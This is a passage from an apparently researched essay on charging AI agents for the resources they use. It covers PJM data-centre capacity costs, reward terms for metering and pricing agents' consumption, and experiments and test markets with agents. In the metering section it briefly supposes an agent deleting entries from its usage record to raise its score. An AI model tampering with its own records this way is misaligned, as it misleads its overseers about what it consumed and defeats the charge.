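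The *Market Monitor Report* (2026) from Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor, estimates that data centres account for $6.3 billion of the $16.4 billion cost of the July auction and $29.4 billion, or 46%, of the total cost over four auctions. The table combines these figures with earlier ones from Monitoring Analytics (2026), Utility Dive and RTO Insider.

| Year of delivery | Data centre demand in the forecast | Auction revenue due to data centres |
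|---|---|---|
| 2025/26 | 7,927 MW | $9.3 billion |
| 2026/27 | 11,993 MW | $7.3 billion |
| 2027/28 | 17,071 MW | $6.5 billion |
| 2028/29 | 21,470 MW | $6.3 billion |

The cost falls while demand nearly triples, largely because PJM has capped the price since the first of these auctions. According to Power Magazine, the July auction would have cost about $29.7 billion without the cap. A capped price no longer shows what other people give up. Charles River Associates' *Grid under pressure* reports that the auction for 2027/28 left PJM with a reserve margin of 14.8%, below its target of 20%. Customers there face a higher risk of blackouts, a loss that the price of capacity doesn't include.

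The monitor's estimate is the difference between the auction's actual revenue and the revenue it would have raised with no data centres in the forecast. The equivalent figure in the machine-hour market is the $1,800 that the owners gain, not the $1,650 of lost use or the $1,350 that the other users lose. Monitoring Analytics' *Proposed reliability backstop auction design V6* (2026) describes the $23 billion from the first three auctions as a cost imposed on existing customers, although data centres pay part of it themselves.

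Data centres make up about 15% of the capacity in the July auction. As a rough estimate, if they pay 15% of the bill, they pay about $2.5 billion and other customers pay $13.9 billion. Without data centres, other customers would have paid $10.1 billion, so their bill rises by about $3.8 billion rather than $6.3 billion. Most of this increase is a transfer to the owners of power plants.

No single data centre caused it. The monitor removes all of them from the forecast at once, which is the right comparison for the whole industry. If each data centre instead paid for the difference it makes with all the others still in the forecast, the charges could add up to a very different total, as they do with the 30 copies.

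### Who paid, and what the critics say

The increase shows up first in wholesale prices. Utility Dive (2026) reports that a megawatt-hour in PJM cost $116.53 over the first seven months of 2026, up from $79.57 a year earlier. PJM's market monitor attributes $10.48 of the 2026 price to data centres, so by that figure most of the increase came from elsewhere. But the figure covers only capacity, and the monitor's president, Joseph Bowring, argues in Utility Dive's *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (2026) that data centres have also raised the cost of energy and transmission.

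How much of this reaches a household depends on its utility and state regulators, according to Industrial Info Resources' *Data Centers Create About US$6.3 Billion in Electric Costs*. PJM notes that the $16.4 billion is not what customers pay, because some utilities own power plants or have fixed contracts and so avoid the auction price. In Ohio, according to Faivre and Cen, one utility told residential customers to expect a $27 increase in their bills in June 2025, partly because of data centres.

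Some critics put more of the blame on PJM. In *Full of Cold Air*, Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) reconstructed the model PJM uses to decide how much capacity it needs. They estimate that errors in the model cost residents $12 billion between 2025 and 2027, though their firm sells access to its own version. Charles River Associates lists plant closures and a shortage of new plants as causes alongside the growth in demand. The monitor accepts that data centres did not cause the whole increase. RTO Insider quotes the monitor's view that supply might have become tight without them, but slowly enough for the market to adjust.

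These explanations can overlap. Data centres and PJM's errors could each account for the same increase if neither would have caused it alone, as with the two agents that together crashed the hospital's server. The $12 billion and the monitor's $23 billion could both be correct, and subtracting one from the other would be meaningless.

A more serious complaint is that many of the data centres haven't been built. Unbuilt data centres accounted for $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion that the monitor attributed to data centres in the auction for 2027/28, according to Utility Dive. Forecasts of their demand are unreliable because developers cancel projects and may ask several utilities about the same one. *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (Howland, November 2026) reported that utilities had lowered their forecasts, so an extra purchase of capacity that PJM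 had planned at 6,800 megawatts might shrink to 630.

Monitoring Analytics wants to take new data centres out of the main auction. They would have to sign 15-year contracts with new power plants, either directly or through a separate auction. That auction would include every data centre of at least 5 megawatts without such a contract. Monitoring Analytics chose this low threshold partly to stop developers from splitting large projects into small ones. In March 2026, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies pledged to protect consumers from price increases caused by their data centres. Bowring says they can't keep this promise under PJM's current rules.

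In the market where owners can add machines, such a separation would cost an extra $75. If the agent has to bring 30 new hours of its own, other users keep their 60 hours at $40, and the new hours cost $1,425 to produce. When everyone shares one market, the loss is $1,350. Separation costs more because some users would have given up an hour for less than it costs to produce another.

Paying a little more in total to keep households' bills stable could be reasonable, because households can't easily insure themselves against a sudden rise in electricity prices and new power plants take years to build. An economist who ignores pecuniary externalities would still call the $75 a waste, and add that old customers have no better claim to the existing plants than new ones.

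The dispute continued in late 2026. *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction until data centers cut* (Howland, 2026) reported that the monitor and state consumer advocates wanted PJM to postpone another auction, planned for December, until it had removed data centres from the forecast. They warned that going ahead could cost consumers billions of dollars unnecessarily. A resource charge based on metered electricity would miss this cost, because a data centre that exists only in a forecast uses none. To include it, the designer would have to charge for the capacity that an agent's owner reserves, from the day of the reservation.

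## Building the charge into an agent's objective

The designer meters what the agent uses and must also record any capacity the agent reserves in order to charge for it. The designer then chooses a price for each item, corrects the prices with the largest known errors, and adds up the charges across all sub-agents. Finally, the designer multiplies the total by the weight λ and subtracts the result from the task reward.

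*The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents* (2026) writes the objective of agents that use tools in the same form. Its cost term can represent things such as the number of calls to outside tools, fees, delay or risk, whereas a resource charge includes only what other people give up.

### Recording what the agent uses

Much of a language-model agent's resource use is already recorded on an invoice. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds the cost of the tokens an agent reads and writes, at the model provider's prices, to the cost of each web search or page visit, at its price per call. A search costs more than its fee because the agent also uses tokens to read the results.

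A series of cheap steps can still add up to an expensive task. *xRouter* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore meters both single steps and whole tasks. The system either answers a question itself or passes it to other models, and it logs the model, prompt, number of tokens and time taken so that someone can check the bill.

Invoices leave out free inputs, hours on machines the laboratory already owns, and machines that the agent reserves but leaves idle, so the meter needs an entry for each. The agent must also be unable to edit the record, since deleting an entry would raise its score as much as not using the resource.

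### Choosing prices

The charge in an agent's objective should use the price at the time and place of use. Many providers charge the same per token at noon as at midnight, although an extra request at a busy time slows everyone else's. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) treats this congestion as an externality and argues that platforms should make agents bear its cost.

Researchers who train agents to be efficient often adjust costs in ways that don't suit an impact penalty. *CARE-PO* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2026) lowers the penalty for each tool call when the task is harder. That is sensible if the aim is to stop waste, but a web search takes the same from other people whether the question is hard or easy. *ToolOrchestra* (Su, Diao and colleagues, 2025) rescales costs within each batch of attempts, from the cheapest to the most expensive. Attempts that cost $1 and $2 in one batch then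 get the same cost scores as attempts that cost $1,000 and $2,000 in another, so the scores don't reflect the size of the bill.

When the designer adds corrections, the most likely mistake is to count something twice. If the laboratory rents a machine for $2 an hour, that price already covers the electricity, so a separate charge for electricity would count it again. The smoke from the power station does need a separate charge, unless the station's operator already pays for it.

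### Things that last

Suppose the laboratory buys a server for $10,000 and expects to resell it for $7,000 a year later. Keeping it for the year costs $3,000 in lost value and $500 in interest at 5%, a total of $3,500, or about 40 cents an hour. The agent should pay that amount as rent. If the designer charged the full $10,000 on the day of purchase, the agent would prefer to rent a similar machine for 4,000 hours at $2 an hour, although that costs more than twice as much as owning one for a year. If the designer charged nothing after the purchase, the agent would treat every hour as free.

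The 40 cents is an average. If somebody else would pay $2 for an hour on the server at a busy time, that hour should cost the agent $2.

The calculation should use the resale value expected at the start, because an unexpected change in price is a poor measure of what other people went without. If an agent buys a field for $500,000 and sells it a year later for an unexpectedly high $550,000, the agent gains $25,000 after interest. A farmer who would have paid $15,000 to rent the field still lost a year's use of it, so the charge should be $15,000.

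### Gross and net spending

A charge on gross spending penalises every purchase. An agent that buys $1,000 of timber and sells the chairs it makes for $1,100 is charged for the full $1,000, although its customers now have the chairs. A charge on net spending subtracts the revenue from the sale, which leaves −$100. But an agent that buys $1 billion of wheat and sells it a week later for $1.002 billion has net spending of −$2 million, so the charge would not restrain it at all, however much of the market it held that week.

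Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) shows how little net spending can reveal about how much agents trade. In a December 2025 experiment, 69 employees let AI agents buy and sell their belongings for them. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Each employee received a gift card for $100, plus the value of what they sold and minus the value of what they bought. Every dollar one employee spent was another's income, so net spending across the group was zero and would have been zero for any number of deals.

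A workable compromise lets the agent subtract from its resource use only what it returns in time for others to use. If it reserves 100 machine-hours and releases 40 early enough, it pays for 60. The designer can also charge the agent rent on goods it holds for resale. At 5% annual interest, the rent on $1 billion of wheat is about $960,000 a week. That may be too little to stop a profitable trade, so a designer worried about a large trading agent should also limit how much it may hold.

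### Adding up over sub-agents

An agent that isn't charged for its sub-agents' work would have an incentive to delegate everything. *COLLATOR* (2026), a method for training a model to organise a team of agents, avoids this by including the workers' tokens in the organiser's reward, weighted according to the capacity of the models the workers use.

The total should exclude payments within the team. If the main agent pays a sub-agent $100, and the sub-agent spends $80 of that on machine-hours, adding the two gives $180, but the team has taken only $80 worth of resources from others.

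Internal prices can also be poor guides to cost. In *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (2026), agents translated between pairs of languages and bid for work they could sell on to the next translator. When only one buyer wanted the work, it learned to bid almost nothing, which could leave the agents before it unable to cover their running costs. Second-price auctions reduce the incentive to bid low, but could need unlimited subsidies from the platform. A designer should therefore price what the team buys from outside, and calculate how much the team's combined purchases move those prices.

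### Real payments and counted charges

The laboratory's rent compensates the machine's owner, but a charge that exists only in the agent's objective, such as the $8 an hour for soot, discourages use without compensating anyone.

Compensation also has drawbacks. If the laboratory paid the laundry for all the soot damage, the laundry would have no reason to fit a cheap filter. A website that earned a fee for every request might try to attract crawlers. Nobody can pay people who are not yet born, though a designer can subtract an estimate of the harm to them from the agent's objective.

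A counted charge also works only on an agent that pursues the objective containing it. A real payment limits an agent whatever its goals are, because it comes out of an account, and an agent with an empty account can't rent another machine. If the designer isn't sure of the agent's goals, it makes sense to combine the charge with a spending limit.

A limit alone gives an agent no reason to save, so it can use its full allowance even when the last search is worth very little. Regularly telling the agent how much remains can help it use the allowance better, but doesn't remove this problem. Liu and colleagues tested such reminders with Gemini 2.5 Pro on difficult web-search questions. With up to 10 searches and 10 page visits allowed per question, the agent answered 10.3% correctly at an average cost of 5.2 cents. With reminders, accuracy rose to 12.8% and the average cost to 6.8 cents. That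 was still 31% cheaper than an agent allowed 100 of each without reminders, which answered 12.6% correctly.

If the task reward is the laboratory's profit, it already subtracts the laboratory's bills. Subtracting p·z again with λ at 1 would count them twice, so the designer should add only the corrections.

### Setting λ

When λ is 1, a dollar of other people's losses counts as much as a dollar of benefit to the laboratory, which is right if the charge is accurate. A cautious designer might choose a higher λ in case the charge is too low.

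Suppose the laboratory's x-th machine-hour of the day is worth 80 − x dollars to it, and the market price is $40 an hour. With λ at 1, the agent uses 40 hours. With λ at 1.5, it counts each hour as $60 and stops at 20. The 20 hours it gives up were worth $50 each on average, so if the true cost to other people is $40 an hour, the caution wastes $200. If the true cost is $60, the caution saves $200, and if it is $100, $1,000. When the designer thinks a large undercharge is more likely than a large overcharge, λ should be above 1.

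But λ multiplies only what the agent is charged, so raising it also makes free inputs more attractive. If the designer knows which price is too low, correcting that price is better than raising λ.

If λ is too high, the agent may do nothing. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) warns that a strong penalty on tools early in training can teach a model to avoid them altogether, because it never learns when they help. Ye and colleagues saw this with a rival method that compared each attempt with the shortest correct one in its group. After 300 training steps, the largest model's tool calls fell to 0.01 per attempt. A designer could begin with a low λ and raise it once the agent has learned the task.

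Some researchers multiply instead of subtracting. Qian and colleagues use

reward = success × (K − λ × cost)

where success is 1 or 0 and K is a fixed bonus. Cheap failures then earn nothing, which prevents the agent from gaining by giving up early. But a failure scores zero whether it used one machine-hour or a thousand, so an agent that expects to fail has no reason to stop. Other people lose those hours either way, which makes subtraction the better choice for an impact penalty.

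### A complete bill

Suppose the weather laboratory asks its agent for a flood map of a river valley. The agent uses four sub-agents, and its demand for rented machines raises their price from $2 to $2.10 an hour. It also emails 1,000 residents to ask for photographs of past floods.

| Item | Calculation | Charge | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-hours, main agent | 1,000 × $2 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
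| Machine-hours, sub-agents | 4,000 × $2 | $8,000 | $8,000 |
| Price movement | 5,000 × half of 10 cents | $250 | $0–$500 |
| Technician | 10 hours × $40 | $400 | $150–$400 |
| Laboratory's own server, one week | $3,500 ÷ 52 | $67 | $48–$87 |
| Statistics package, list price $500 | Cost of one more copy | $0 | $0 |
| Harm from power stations | 5 megawatt-hours × $101 | $505 | $200–$505 |
| Residents' time | 1,000 minutes at $18 an hour | $300 | $50–$1,500 |
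| **Total** | | **$11,522** | **$10,448–$12,992** |

The laboratory's invoices come to $11,400, made up of $10,500 for machines at the new price, $400 for the technician and $500 for the software. The two totals are close only by coincidence, because the invoices include a software licence that costs other people nothing and leave out the smoke and the emails.

The estimate of harm from the power stations uses Muller's national average, and the lower figure assumes a smaller value for carbon dioxide. The effect on the price might be zero if the price would have risen anyway. The residents' time is the least certain item, because a resident might delete the email in 10 seconds or spend five minutes looking for a photograph.

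That uncertainty hardly affects whether to make the map. If the map is worth $14,000 to the laboratory, the agent should go ahead with λ at 1 even at the top of the range. With λ at 1.5, the expected bill counts as $17,283, and the agent would have to find a cheaper plan. But the uncertainty does affect whether to send the emails. If the photographs add $800 to the map's value, the emails are worthwhile only if they take residents less than 2 minutes 40 seconds each. The agent could email 50 residents first and ask how long it took them.

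### Agents trained with a price

Experiments with language models show that a charge can reduce what an agent uses, though they nearly always measure the cost to the user. Ye and colleagues first examined 221 attempts by two untrained models at research questions that require web searches and other tools. In 83% of the attempts, the agent made at least one tool call it could have skipped or merged with another.

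They then trained three sizes of the Qwen3.5 model with a price on each call and a tag in the prompt that set the price high or low. The table gives the share of questions each model answered correctly and its average number of calls.

| Model size | Before training | High price per call | Low price per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 27.5%, 8.3 calls | 31.9%, 5.0 calls | 31.9%, 7.6 calls |
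| 9 billion | 40.2%, 8.3 calls | 39.8%, 3.4 calls | 43.8%, 4.4 calls |
| 27 billion | 51.3%, 10.7 calls | 57.4%, 5.2 calls | 54.7%, 6.1 calls |

Some of the improvement in accuracy may come from the training itself rather than the price. In the 9-billion-parameter model with the high price, more than half of the saving came from attempts that had previously reached the limit of 20 calls, and almost all of those attempts had failed. But about a fifth of the calls the model dropped were necessary. It also became less accurate on all four sets of simpler questions, where there was less waste to remove, falling from 75.8% to 63.2% on one.

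An agent may also use less without responding to the price. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) trained a small model to read data files in unknown formats. The model could check one feature of the format at a time or run its code to see whether it worked, and each action carried a penalty in its reward. The relative size of the two penalties varied, but the trained model always ran a check first, even when running the code carried the smaller penalty. If an agent like this were charged hourly electricity prices, it would largely ignore the changes from hour to hour.

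The model seems to have lacked information rather than the ability to reason. In a simpler game, a prize was in one of three boxes, and each look inside a box reduced the prize's value. The model followed the best strategy in 23% of games when it had to guess the odds, and in 94% when Ding and colleagues told it the probability for each box. On the file task, giving the model estimated probabilities as well as training made it respond to the price and raised its average reward from 0.259 to 0.268.

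Su and colleagues came closest to charging a market price. They trained a small model to choose among tools and larger models, charged it the dollar cost of each one it used, and varied the prices during training. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, the small model scored 37.1%, compared with 35.1% for GPT-5 working alone, and was 2.5 times as efficient. On two other tests, it beat GPT-5 at about 30% of the cost.

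The costs in these experiments were the number of calls, a discount the researchers chose, or the user's bill. Making fewer calls frees some capacity for other people, but the agent's reward would have been the same if its requests had crashed a volunteer's website.

### Test markets

Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace is a simulated market in which AI agents buy from other AI agents. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, ran it with 33 customers and 99 businesses, and with 100 customers and 300 businesses. The customers wanted a meal or building work with particular features, and each customer's score was

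score = value of the order if it meets every requirement − price paid

The right item is valued at twice the average price of the items. If the average meal costs $15, an agent scores 18 for buying the right meal at $12 and −12 for buying the wrong one at the same price.

GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible total score when the search system gave them the three best matches. With 100 ordinary search results instead of three, total scores in the larger restaurant market fell by 4% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 with little reasoning, and 65% for Claude Sonnet 4. Agents accepted the first offer they received between 60% and 100% of the time. These models are now old, but if newer ones behave similarly, a business can gain more by replying quickly than by cutting its price, and prices may stay well above cost.

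The score measures what customers gain after paying, so it excludes the businesses' profits and any loss to outsiders. If an agent books the last table at a restaurant, for example, the score doesn't count the loss to the family that wanted it. Shahidi and colleagues note that using an agent can make sense for each person and still lead to a poor result overall, particularly when agents impose costs on one another.

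Project Deal used real goods and money, but it also measured how well the agents served their users. Anthropic ran the market four times with different mixes of its models. The same owner's broken folding bicycle sold to the same buyer for $65 when the stronger model was the seller and $38 when the weaker one was. Here too, the price partly reflected the model's bargaining skill.

Tomašev and colleagues, in *Virtual Agent Economies*, propose markets designed for AI agents from the start. Their auctions with equal budgets follow the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who considered a division fair if nobody would swap their own goods and unspent money for anyone else's. They add that a market can also share out burdens, including the carbon emissions from running agents and the local effects of what agents do.

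*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Zhang and Chen, 2026) uses a simple rule that could run such an auction. Each agent gets a share of a fixed capacity equal to its share of the total bids. If three agents bid 10, 20 and 30 tokens of an agents' currency for 60 machine-hours, they get 10, 20 and 30 hours at one token per hour. If a fourth bids 60, the price doubles, the fourth gets 30 hours and the others lose half of theirs. The paper tests whether language models bidding under this rule coordinate or simply bid for themselves.

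If every agent gets an equal budget, a person could cheat by registering 1,000 agents and collecting 1,000 budgets. *Virtual Agent Economies* suggests requiring proof that each account belongs to a different person, through vouching by other people or an iris scan. It also proposes tracing credit back through a chain of agents, so that an agent earns something when another uses its work. The same record could be used to trace charges back to the agent that started a job. People who have no agent, or don't want one, would still need another way to make their preferences known.

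A separate currency could also keep a crash among agents from spreading. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading helped drive American share prices down within minutes, and Tomašev and colleagues worry that faster and more capable agents could cause a similar crash in the wider economy. But the more completely a currency is cut off, the less its prices measure losses outside the market. A machine-hour might cost two tokens because few agents want it that night, while the electricity it uses is scarce and expensive for everyone else. The designer would then have to add the cost of the electricity in dollars and choose an exchange rate between dollars and tokens.
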